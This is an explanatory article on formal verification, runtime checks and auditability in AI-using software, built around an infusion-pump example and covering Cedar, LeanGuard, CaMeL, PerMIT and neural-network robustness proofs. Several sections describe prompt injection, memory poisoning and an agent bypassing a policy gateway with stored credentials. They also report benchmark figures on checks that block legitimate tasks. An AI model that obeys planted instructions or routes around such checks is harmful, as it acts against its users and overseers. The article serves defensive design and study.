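# Formally verified and auditable components in software that uses AI, and the barriers to adopting them

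## Basic ideas of proof and audit in software with machine learning

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires. Engineers have used it for decades on small pieces of software whose failure can kill, such as train controls and aircraft systems. In auditing, a system records what it did and an outsider later examines the record. Both techniques suit conventional code, which programmers write line by line and which makes up most of the software in systems that use machine learning. The exception is the learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data. People can seldom specify what a learned model should do for every input, so engineers can prove much less about it.

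### A hospital infusion system

A hospital system might use a learned model to control how fast a pump delivers a sedative into a patient's vein. Every minute, the model reads the patient's weight, blood pressure and current infusion rate, and proposes a new rate. The rest of the system is conventional software, including the code that loads and runs the model. A patient-data interface fetches the readings from the hospital's records and converts their units. A dose check compares the proposed rate with the limits for that drug and that patient. Pump firmware, the program inside the pump itself, turns an approved rate into motor steps. An operating system shares the processor and memory among these programs, and a log records what each one did.

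The system is invented, but researchers have built something similar. In *Transport physics‐informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps*, Chandran Suja, Detry and colleagues (2025) trained agents by trial and reward to set the rates of several pumps at once, and kept every rate between a minimum and a maximum. They tested the pumps on a bench, with food dyes in place of drugs. Most other work is further from clinical use. Of the five studies in the summary table of *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, four were done in simulation.

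The claim that machine-learning code makes up only a small share of such systems goes back to Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Google engineers about maintenance costs. They drew the machine-learning code as a small black box in the middle of a vast infrastructure. They also warned that glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages, could come to make up 95% or more of a mature system, leaving 5% or less for machine learning. This figure, their best known, is an estimate of how a project can end up and is not based on a count.

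Someone did count later. Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, examined 2,928 open-source Python projects and found that on average 42% of the files and 34% of the functions related to machine learning. In a hand-classified sample, the projects that used machine learning to do a job for end users had lower shares, 31% and 24%. These figures sit well above 5%, partly because Sens and colleagues counted any function that calls a machine-learning library, and a programmer wrote that function by hand like any other. (Strictly, no line of code is learned at all. What training produces is a file of numbers.)

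The model in a language-model agent often runs on someone else's servers, and the agent's own code is entirely conventional. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven such agents, most of them built for programming work, and found between about 5,000 and 1.1 million lines around the model. In the commercial-grade agents, most of this code served safety, the user interface and extensions. Even the smallest agent therefore has thousands of lines of conventional code to which proof and audit could be applied.

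### Specification and proof

Inside the dose check sits a small function that programmers usually call "clamp". It takes a proposed rate x and two limits, lo and hi, all of them whole numbers (tenths of a millilitre per hour, say), and returns a result r:

```
clamp(x, lo, hi):
    if x < lo: return lo
    if x > hi: return hi
    return x
```

Its specification consists of a precondition, which the calling code must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function must then deliver.

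- **Precondition:** lo ≤ hi.
- **Postcondition:** lo ≤ r ≤ hi; and if lo ≤ x ≤ hi, then r = x.

A specification of this kind constrains the result but leaves the method open. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, a survey of about thirty verified systems in use, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) give the example of a square-root routine whose result, for any x ≥ 0, must be non-negative and have a square within a stated distance of x.

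The proof for clamp goes by cases, one for each way through the code.

- Suppose x < lo. The function returns lo. Clearly lo ≤ lo, and lo ≤ hi by the precondition, so r lies in the range. The proposal lay outside the limits, so the requirement that r = x does not apply.
- Suppose x ≥ lo and x > hi. The function returns hi, which is at least lo by the precondition and no greater than itself. Again x lay outside the limits.
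- Suppose x ≥ lo and x ≤ hi. The function returns x, which lies in the range and equals x.

These cases cover all whole numbers, so the postcondition holds for every input that satisfies the precondition. The precondition is necessary because, with x = 7, lo = 10 and hi = 5, the function returns 10, which exceeds the upper limit.

The proof depends just as much on the phrase "whole numbers". Computers usually store fractions in a floating-point format, which includes a special value, "not a number", for the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with that value is false. If clamp received it as input, both tests would be false and the function would pass the value on to the pump. The last case of the proof would no longer hold, because "neither below lo nor above hi" would not imply "between them".

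Verifying a larger program requires combining such results. The standard notation {P} A {Q} means that if condition P holds before the code A runs, condition Q holds afterwards. Huang and colleagues give the rule for running one piece of code after another: {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} together imply {P} A; B {R}. Suppose A is the call to clamp, and B multiplies its result r by 4 to get motor steps. If lo ≤ hi before A runs, then lo ≤ r ≤ hi afterwards. If lo ≤ r ≤ hi before B runs, the step count is between 4·lo and 4·hi afterwards, provided the product fits in the machine's number format, which must also be proved. By the rule, if lo ≤ hi at the start, running A and then B gives a step count between 4·lo and 4·hi.

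The rule works only when the condition one part guarantees matches the condition the next part requires. If the patient-data interface guarantees a weight in pounds and the dose check requires kilograms, each part can meet its own specification while the system overdoses the patient. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, complain that most research on verifying machine learning treats the model alone and little of it covers interactions between a system's components.

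### Proof checkers and the trusted base

A reader can check the clamp proof by eye, but proofs about real programs can run to many thousands of lines, and people miss errors in them. Engineers therefore write these proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, where a proof checker compares every step with a fixed set of logical rules. Checking a proof this way requires no ingenuity, even if finding it took months. As long as the checker is correct, a proof it accepts is valid whether a person or a program wrote it.

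That last condition explains why designers keep checkers small. The developers of seL4, a compact operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, point out that they used Isabelle/HOL, whose engineers set out to minimise the code that a user has to trust. Designers can also go some way towards proving the checker itself. Huang and colleagues describe Milawa, a theorem prover built in layers, in which each layer verifies the more elaborate one above it. The bottom layer has a soundness proof in a different prover, HOL4, which has no soundness proof of its own.

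The checker is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. For clamp, the trusted base also includes the compiler, which translates the source text into machine instructions, the processor that executes them, and the operating system, which must stop other programs from overwriting lo and hi. The specification is also part of it, because it may describe the wrong behavior.

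The trusted base of a real component tends to include a lot of unverified software. Huang and colleagues trace the dependencies of HACL\*, a verified library of cryptographic functions, and find that only the C compiler CompCert is also verified. The verifier, the tool that generates the C code, the standard C library and Linux are all unverified.

Further work can shrink a trusted base. The paper *seL4* assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. An automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output for the kernel at moderate optimisation levels, so users of seL4 compiled that way no longer have to trust the compiler or the linker. The project's page *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the hardware, the management of caches and address translation, and about 1,200 lines of boot code. Reviewers know which low-level parts need checking and have reviewed them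 by hand, though this is weaker than proof.

### What testing can and cannot show

A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If x, lo and hi are 32-bit numbers, clamp has 2⁹⁶ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 2.5 trillion years.

Testers therefore try only a sample of inputs, chosen according to what they expect. Suppose a programmer copies x into a 16-bit variable, which holds values up to 65,535 and then starts again from zero. A proposal of 65,541 becomes 5, and the pump receives a plausible rate that the model never proposed. Tests with ordinary clinical rates would all pass, but an attempted proof would fail because the function no longer returns x for every x within every permitted pair of limits.

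Huang and colleagues explain that the evidence from testing and proof is asymmetric. A failing test proves that a program is wrong, but however many tests pass, the program may still be wrong. A successful proof shows that the program is correct for all inputs, relative to its specification and trusted base. A failed attempt at proof is inconclusive because the program may be faulty or the tool may have been unable to decide. No tool can decide every case, since program correctness is undecidable for any useful programming language.

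Testing has one advantage over proof in that it can run the real compiled program on the real pump, including the parts assumed correct in the proof, so a careful team does both. Many teams do little of either. Sens and colleagues found at least one unit test (a test of a single function or class) in only 33% of the projects they studied, and in those the tests directly covered a median of 6% of the functions. Makers of hospital equipment presumably do better than the average GitHub project.

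### Full correctness and single properties

The specification of clamp given above has a gap. A version that returns hi for every proposal outside the limits would meet the postcondition, but it would return the maximum dose when the proposal is too low. To exclude it, the specification must add that r = lo when x < lo, and r = hi when x > hi. The original code also satisfies these clauses, as the first two cases of the proof show. The specification now determines the result for every permitted input, and a proof that the code meets it establishes what Huang and colleagues call "full functional correctness", meaning that the specification covers all relevant aspects of the program's behaviour.

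Engineers often settle for proving one property, commonly the absence of memory errors, meaning that the program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Such a proof for the patient-data interface would rule out a malformed record overwriting the dose limits, but it would not show that the interface fetched the right patient's weight.

A proof of functional correctness usually establishes memory safety too. For C programs, the developers of seL4 note that it rules out buffer overflows, memory leaks and similar errors. It also takes more work than proving memory safety alone, because someone has to write down the intended behaviour and often many intermediate conditions to guide the tool. Memory safety needs no such description, since the rule that a program must stay within its own memory is the same for any program. To interpret a claim that software is "formally verified",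 a reader therefore needs to know which property was proved.

### Three ways to obtain a proof

In interactive proof, a person directs the argument and the proof assistant tracks what has been proved and what remains. For clamp, the user would tell the assistant to split on whether x < lo, see which goals remain, and prove them one at a time. The method can handle very deep properties, but it requires skilled labour. In Rocq, called Coq until March 2025, the user can also extract a running program directly from the proof.

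Automated solvers look for a counterexample. To prove the range property, the tool checks whether any values exist with lo ≤ hi for which clamp returns something below lo or above hi. If the solver establishes that none exist, the property holds. Most such tools use SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which decide logical formulas about things such as numbers and arrays. The programmer writes the specification beside the code, and the tool is meant to do the rest automatically. Often it can't complete the proof, and the programmer then adds hints, rewrites the code or corrects the specification before trying again.

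Model checking explores every state that a system can reach. It suits the pump firmware, where a fault may depend on the order of events, such as a nurse pressing stop just as a new rate arrives. The tool would generate every possible sequence of events and report any in which the motor keeps running after the stop. Because the number of states grows too quickly to check them all, engineers check a simplified model, for instance one that records only whether a number is zero. A suitable simplification preserves every real fault of the kind being checked, so finding none in the model proves that the system has none. The simplification can also create false alarms, because the model doesn't distinguish 1 from 2, and engineers must then refine it. Some simplifications run each loop only two or three times, which leaves longer runs unchecked.

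### Verified and auditable

A component is auditable if someone who neither built nor runs it can establish what it did from the evidence it leaves, and can detect any later changes to that evidence. Auditability is separate from correctness. Suppose a patient is harmed, and the hospital has a clamp function that was proved correct but keeps no records. Investigators know that any call to the function returned a rate within the limits it received, but they cannot tell what rate the model proposed, which limits were in force, or whether the pump's software called the function at all.

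Conversely, a system can keep a good log and still cause harm. For example, the log may show, minute by minute and beyond dispute, that the system gave a patient ten times the intended dose.

Existing agents meet the definition to different degrees. OpenHands, one of the agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, appends every event to a persistent log, one file per event, from which a developer can replay a session. This log supplies the evidence, but it does not by itself reveal whether an administrator later edited a file. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool with hash-chained audit logs, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one.

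A component can also be both formally verified and auditable. The infusion system's log is conventional code, and an engineer could prove that its append function never drops or reorders an entry. The proof would cover only the entries that reach the log, and it would not show that their contents are correct. If the dose check sends a wrong number, the log will store it unchanged.

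## Verified checks on a model's actions

The learned model in the infusion system affects the patient only through the pump. Engineers can therefore leave the model unverified and verify a small component between the model and the pump. This component, called a runtime check, compares each action the model outputs with a stated limit and blocks any action that would exceed it. The system then switches to a simple, predictable fallback, such as stopping the pump. If the check and the fallback work correctly, the system stays within the limit however bad the model's outputs are, so the proof does not have to describe the model.

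### Simplex, runtime assurance and shields

Control engineers used this arrangement long before language models. In the 1990s Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture so that they could try new control software on a running machine without endangering it. Simplex pairs a complicated, unverified controller, which performs better, with a simple one that engineers understand thoroughly. A decision module lets the complicated controller run until the machine is about to leave the set of states from which the simple one could recover, then switches to the simple one. The module has to check only whether the simple controller could still recover after a proposed action, not whether the action is a good one.

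The fallback therefore determines how early the check has to step in. A pump can stop, but an aircraft's fallback has to be a manoeuvre, so the check must act while there is still room to fly it. F-16 fighters of the US Air Force have carried such a system since 2014, although it checks the actions of a pilot rather than a model. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, and takes the controls when the two are about to meet. Aviation engineers call the general method runtime assurance, and in 2017 the standards body ASTM International published a practice for applying it to aircraft functions that are too complex to verify in the usual way.

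In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, researchers call the check a shield. A shield can be computed from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The computation starts with every state that satisfies the rule and removes each state in which every available action could, according to the model, lead outside the set. Removing a state can leave other states without a safe action, so the computation repeats until there are no more states to remove. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the system inside the set, and the shield permits only such actions. Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions, while others let it choose freely and replace a bad choice. The guarantee no longer holds if the real environment can do something that the model excludes.

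### A limit on the total dose

The clamp function keeps each rate between two limits, but a long run of permitted rates can still add up to an overdose. To prevent this, the dose check has to track the total. Suppose it makes a decision every Δ hours. Let D be the dose given so far, Dmax the most that the patient may receive, and τ the time that the pump takes to stop. The check accepts a rate r for the next Δ hours only if

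D + r(Δ + τ) ≤ Dmax

and otherwise stops the pump. The pump delivers rΔ during the period, and rτ is what would still flow if the next decision were to stop.

Suppose D = 38 ml, Dmax = 40 ml and Δ = 0.5 h, and the model proposes a rate of 4 ml/h. If τ = 0, the left side is 38 + 4 × 0.5 = 40 ml, which equals Dmax, so the check accepts the rate. If τ = 0.1 h (six minutes), the left side is 38 + 4 × 0.6 = 40.4 ml, which exceeds Dmax, so the check rejects it. The highest rate it would then accept is 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3 ml/h.

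A proof that the total never exceeds Dmax needs several assumptions.

- At the start the pump is at rest and D ≤ Dmax. Dmax stays fixed afterwards.
- The check receives the true value of D, its arithmetic is exact, and no rate is negative.
- A decision takes place every Δ hours without fail, and nothing except the check can set the pump's rate.
- The pump never runs faster than the rate last accepted, and a new rate takes effect at once.
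- A stop command always reaches the pump, which comes to rest within τ hours, and τ is no longer than Δ.

The proof uses induction over the decisions to establish that D + pτ ≤ Dmax at each one, where p is the rate at which the pump is then running. This means that stopping the pump at any decision would keep the total within the limit.

- **Start.** The pump is at rest, so p = 0, and D ≤ Dmax by assumption.
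- **After a refusal.** Suppose the claim holds at some decision and the check refuses the proposal. The pump delivers at most pτ more, so the total stays at or below D + pτ, which is at most Dmax. By the next decision the pump is at rest, and the claim holds again with p = 0.
- **After an acceptance.** Suppose the claim holds and the check accepts r. During the period the total rises to at most D + rΔ, which is below the limit because D + rΔ + rτ ≤ Dmax. At the next decision the pump is running at r, and this same inequality is the claim.

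The claim therefore holds at every decision, and the total also stays within the limit between decisions. The states with D + pτ ≤ Dmax form the kind of set that a shield computation finds.

If a new rate doesn't take effect at once, as the check assumes, the total can go over the limit. Suppose the pump needs six minutes to slow down as well as to stop. At D = 30.5 ml the check accepts 15 ml/h, since 30.5 + 15 × 0.6 = 39.5. Half an hour later D is 38 ml and the model proposes 3 ml/h. The check accepts this too, since 38 + 3 × 0.6 = 39.8. But the pump runs at 15 ml/h for another 0.1 h and at 3 ml/h for the remaining 0.4 h, so the total reaches 38 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 40.7 ml, which is over the limit even though the code has met its specification.

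To repair the rule, the engineer replaces rτ with max(p, r)τ, which allows for the faster of the old and new rates. The left side becomes 38 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 41 ml, and the check stops the pump, with at most 39.5 ml delivered. Tests at steady rates would never reveal the fault, and attempting a proof would reveal it only if the person who wrote the assumptions knew how the pump slows. The proof also assumes that the sensor measures D correctly. If the reading is too low, the patient still receives too much, even though the proof is valid.

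### Permissions for software agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, pay a refund or edit a file. It may also read text written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, concludes that engineers must treat the model as an untrusted actor and put the control on its actions outside the model, where the agent's software calls a tool.

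AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents, and the company released its policy feature for general use in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools refuses every call that no policy permits. It also removes tools that the policies would always refuse from the list that the agent sees, much as some shields do. Administrators write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. A policy that allows refunds below $500 could look like this:

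```
permit(principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the context holds further data, here the amount in the model's tool call. The example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* also requires the user to be John. Other policies start with "forbid". Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

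In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe modeling the Cedar language in 1,673 lines of Lean, a proof assistant, and proving seven properties of the model. Four concern decisions: a forbid policy always wins, a request that no policy permits is refused, every allowed request is permitted by at least one policy, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. Cedar saves time by evaluating only the policies relevant to a request, and they proved that this shortcut never changes the decision. They also proved that Cedar's functions always terminate, and that a policy accepted by the validator, a tool that checks policies before use, never causes a type error such as comparing a number with a name. The validator proof was the hardest. It took 18 person-days, according to *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026).

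These theorems are about Cedar's Lean model, but Amazon runs a different program, written in 15,693 lines of Rust, which is tested against the model rather than proved correct. Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the tools for verifying Rust were not yet good enough, and that C code generated from Lean would be hard to debug. Every day they feed millions of random policies and requests to both programs and look for disagreements. This and related random testing found 21 bugs, while the proof work found four. The testing also missed some bugs. The Rust program once mishandled the "in" operation, which determines whether a user belongs to a group, and the tests never generated an input that revealed the error.

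If a policy causes an error during evaluation, for instance because it misspells an attribute's name, Cedar ignores that policy. A forbid policy with such a mistake therefore forbids nothing. The validator is meant to catch these mistakes, so its soundness proof matters in practice, but only if administrators run the validator and requests fit the declared data format.

An SMT solver can also compare two sets of policies by searching for a request that one allows and the other refuses. AWS gives the example of a discount that excludes limited-edition products. An administrator adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units, which the old policy refused, now gets the discount, so the solver reports the new policy as more permissive, even though the added condition looks like a tightening. In *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and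 colleagues, 2024), such queries took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the paper's example applications. The result depends on the program that translates policies into formulas. *Cedar* lists this translator as verified, but Disselkoen and colleagues were still writing its Lean model that same year, so the machine-checked part was presumably incomplete.

Administrators can describe a policy in English and have a language model draft it in Cedar. The solver then rejects drafts that contain impossible conditions or allow everything. It cannot check whether $500 is the limit the administrator meant, so someone has to read the draft, but the draft is short and written only once.

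Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. The refund policy above limits each refund separately, as clamp limits each rate, so an agent could pay $400 to the same customer ten times unless the application supplied a running total with every request. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a check that keeps a history, so its policies can require that an event occurred earlier, or that a condition has held since that event. They wrote the policies and the decision procedure in Lean and run those same definitions, so there is no separate product to test against a proved model. They proved that the procedure allows a call only if the call and its history satisfy the policy's formal meaning. Unlike Cedar, the check refuses the call if a policy hits an error or missing data.

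LeanGuard also takes its facts from the application's database, not from the model. A policy can allow the wrong action if the values it checks are wrong. In another of AWS's examples, a discount requires a "Platinum" customer and at least 50 units. The customer's status comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity. If the discount tool doesn't compare that quantity with the real order, a Platinum customer can get the discount on a smaller order when the model enters 50.

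### Tracking where data came from

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to Bob, and the agent gets Bob's address from a web page where an attacker has replaced it with their own. A permission check would allow the call because the user is allowed to send reports, and the report would go to the attacker. A check must account for where the address came from to catch this.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and his colleagues published in 2025, tracks where data came from and who may receive it. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's source and permitted recipients. When the program combines values, the result inherits the restrictions of each. Before every tool call, the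 interpreter checks these records against a policy and may ask the user to confirm. The untrusted text cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives that text. However, the text can still supply a false address, which the policy has to block.

The argument for CaMeL's security is on paper. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that CaMeL's designers left formal verification as future work. PerMIT applies a similar separation to an agent's long-term memory, where poisoned text can lie unused for many sessions before it does harm. The acting model never reads untrusted memories directly. It receives handles, which are labels that stand for stored values without revealing them. To use a value, the agent must send it through a gate that displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, then waits for a decision.

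Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design and checked them in Lean. By "action integrity", every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that someone approved at the gate, character for character, for that tool. "Reasoning integrity" compares two runs with the same user input and the same random choices, whose untrusted memories may differ in any way. In symbols,

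DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

where DT(ρ) is everything that the gate displayed in run ρ together with the decisions made there, and Beh(ρ) is everything that the agent did. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only by changing what appears at the gate. The theorems assume that the system labels each value's source correctly, never alters stored entries and displays values faithfully.

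The Lean proofs cover a model of the memory system for a single user. Jiang and colleagues give pen-and-paper arguments for the rest, including how batches of confirmations fit into a full run and the whole scheme for sharing approved memories among many users. Under assumed error rates for the reviewers in that scheme, they derive that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.896% chance of gaining general approval in one attempt. No proof connects the Lean model to the software that a company would deploy.

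Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in memory for a later session. With one common memory design and no defence, attacks succeeded in 0%, 10%, 20% and 80% of cases with the four language models tested. With PerMIT and a gate that approved everything, they succeeded in 0% of cases for two models and 10% for the other two, so most of the protection in this test came from keeping untrusted text away from the acting model. No attack succeeded when a language model decided what the gate approved, but the researchers did not test attackers who adapt their text to fool that model. *Action integrity* would hold even if the model were fooled, because the theorem covers only what happens to approved values, not whether they should have been approved. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic solvers,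 makes the general point that a guarantee becomes probabilistic once the final judge is a learned model.

### Checking a model's text against rules

Amazon also sells a check on what a model writes. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow a company's rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the procedure. The service extracts logical rules and variables from a document such as a leave policy, and the customer reviews and tests them. Whenever the company's chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and the answer into statements about those variables, and a solver determines whether the statements agree with the rules.

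Suppose employees with at least 12 months of service may take parental leave. An employee writes that she has worked there for 18 weeks, and the chatbot replies that she qualifies. If the translation records 18 weeks as 18 months, the solver will correctly find that the statements agree with the rule, and the service will report the wrong answer as valid. Only the solver's step is rigorous. Nobody has proved the translation correct, and AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*, a reference page for programmers, lists a confidence score between 0 and 1 for it. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that solvers can make an answer look more rigorous without making it more correct.

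*Position* applies a looser standard, counting a language model that translates into logic, followed by a sound checker, as a certified system because the checker remains sound. That is right about the formal statement, but the employee reads the English one. AgentCore's policies involve a similar translation, but an administrator can read each Cedar policy before it takes effect. Here every answer requires a new translation, which usually nobody reviews.

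AWS acknowledges that a "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. For example, a student's claim that he may submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note can pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. It also says the service does not protect against prompt injection and only reports its findings, so the customer's own code must block any answer that fails. AWS advises against using automated reasoning for subjective decisions that need human judgement.

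### How a check fails

A check has no effect on actions that bypass it. AWS's enforcement applies only to tool traffic routed through the gateway. If an agent can also run arbitrary commands on a machine that holds the password for the refund service, it can contact the service directly without going through the policy check. The proof for the infusion pump similarly assumes that nothing else sets the rate, but a nurse can use the keypad, and another program on the same computer might be able to write to the pump's port. The network and the operating system have to stop software from bypassing the check. LeanGuard refuses tools whose effects its policies can't describe, such as general shell commands. Calls to such tools made up 13% of the calls it stopped on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The same rule would forbid much of a programming agent's work.

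The check may also permit a harmful action. The dose rule limits only the total, so a model that always proposes a rate of zero would pass, even though the patient would stay awake. In PerMIT, an approval covers one value for one tool, with no restriction on the purpose, the time or the other arguments. A user might approve an amount for one payment and an account number for another, and the agent could later combine them in a payment that nobody reviewed.

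Sankar and colleagues tested five small language models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Without a check, the models executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbade, and with LeanGuard they executed none. A language model that judged the conversations against the whole written company policy flagged 9.7% of them without LeanGuard and 5.6% with it. The Lean policy covers only the part of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, so it is not surprising that some violations remained. The percentages are rough because the judge makes mistakes and was grading some of its own conversations.

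A check that refuses every action satisfies any rule about what must never happen, but refusals can also block legitimate work. On τ²-bench, task success fell only slightly, from 72.7% to 68.9%. The drop was much larger on DTap, where Sankar and colleagues gave the agent permission to read records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of that loss comes from the choice of permissions, since legitimate success stayed the same in the telecom tasks, which require no changes to records. Jiang and colleagues cite another benchmark, AgentDyn, in which CaMeL's configurations completed none of the tasks when these changed as the agent worked and no person was there to confirm anything.

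Task success rose for four of the five models when LeanGuard told the agent which rule it had broken and added a hint, compared with a bare refusal. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search for a similar call that the policy would allow. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can offer 40, provided that the task allows a smaller amount. For the pump, the equivalent would be to offer 3.3 ml/h instead of stopping. In a test on recorded refusals, the search repaired 88 of the 252 that were due to a wrong argument, each with a machine-checked proof that the policy allows the new call. LeanGuard does not yet use the search in live operation.

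The other remedy is to have a person confirm the action, which both CaMeL and PerMIT allow. AWS warns that relying mainly on this leads to approval fatigue. A user who has confirmed thirty harmless addresses in a morning may well confirm an attacker's address without reading it.

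## Proving properties of a neural network

A runtime check examines one proposed action at a time. It can keep the sedative rate within a range, but it cannot show that a slightly different blood-pressure reading would have led to nearly the same rate, because that claim covers many inputs. To prove it, engineers have to analyse the network itself, which is possible because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, even though nobody wrote it by hand. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers set in training (the network's parameters), adds up the results and applies a simple function. The most common is ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

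### What can be stated about a network

A specification for a network has the same form as the one for clamp, with a region of inputs as its precondition. For the infusion model, an engineer might require that the proposed rate be at most 2 ml/h whenever systolic pressure is below 80. Other properties compare outputs for different inputs, such as the requirement that lowering only the pressure reading never raises the rate.

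Image classifiers are harder to specify, because nobody can define a stop sign as a condition on pixel values. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, points out that machine learning does best exactly where people lack a good definition of the task. Local robustness gets round this by starting from one image and comparing the network's answers nearby with its answer there. Let fᵢ(x) be the score that the network gives class i for input x, and let t be the class with the highest score. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

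fₜ(x′) > fᵢ(x′) for every i ≠ t and every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for all j

where j runs over the pixel values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, ε = 2/255 lets every value in the image move by two steps in either direction.

The formula does not require t to be the right answer, so a network that labels every picture "dog" is locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool has also proved robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One trained for ε = 2/255 labels 83.5% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For a network of the same design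 trained for a wider guarantee, ε = 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

### Bounding the output

The following network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y ≥ 0. The simplest method computes a range for each quantity in turn.

- a + b lies in [0, 2], and so does ReLU(a + b).
- a − b lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(a − b) lies in [0, 1].
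- y therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0], which is [−1, 2].

This is bound propagation with intervals. The result is correct, since y always lies in [−1, 2], but it doesn't prove that y ≥ 0. y could equal −1 only if ReLU(a + b) were 0, which requires a = 0, and ReLU(a − b) were 1, which requires a = 1. The intervals don't capture the fact that both terms depend on the same a.

Better methods carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Since a + b is never negative, ReLU(a + b) is simply a + b. The graph of ReLU(a − b) has a bend in it, so the tool covers it with a straight line: for z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. This gives

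y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 1)/2 = (a + 3b − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2

which is tighter than −1 but still not enough. Some tools use zonotopes, sets whose coordinates are written in terms of shared variables, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents as an efficient step beyond intervals. They preserve much of the dependence on a and b, and here they also give −1/2.

With all these methods, if the estimated range satisfies the property, so does the network. If the estimated range does not satisfy it, the result may be a false alarm, as in model checking.

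### Splitting into cases

The proof succeeds once the tool considers the sign of a − b.

- If a ≥ b, then ReLU(a − b) = a − b, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is at least 0.
- If a < b, then ReLU(a − b) = 0, so y = a + b, which is at least 0.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y ≥ 0 always. The proof works because within each case the network is a single linear formula, in which the tool can cancel a. Splitting would not have helped with intervals alone. When a ≥ b, interval arithmetic still gives a + b in [0, 2] and a − b in [0, 1], and therefore y in [−1, 2].

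Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The tool first computes bounds for the whole region. If they don't settle whether the property holds, it picks a neuron whose input could have either sign, splits on that sign, and computes new bounds for each case. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. Some tools split the input region instead, for instance into a ≤ 0.5 and a ≥ 0.5. Meanwhile, the tool looks for a counterexample. It stops when it has proved every case, found a counterexample, or run out of time.

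A neuron such as the one computing a + b needs no split, because its input has the same sign throughout the region. Each of the others can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more neurons whose input sign is undecided, which makes the same property harder to prove.

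### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues at Stanford proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. In the same paper they introduced Reluplex, a tool that extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities (unrelated to the Simplex architecture for controllers). Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits into cases only when the repairs keep failing.

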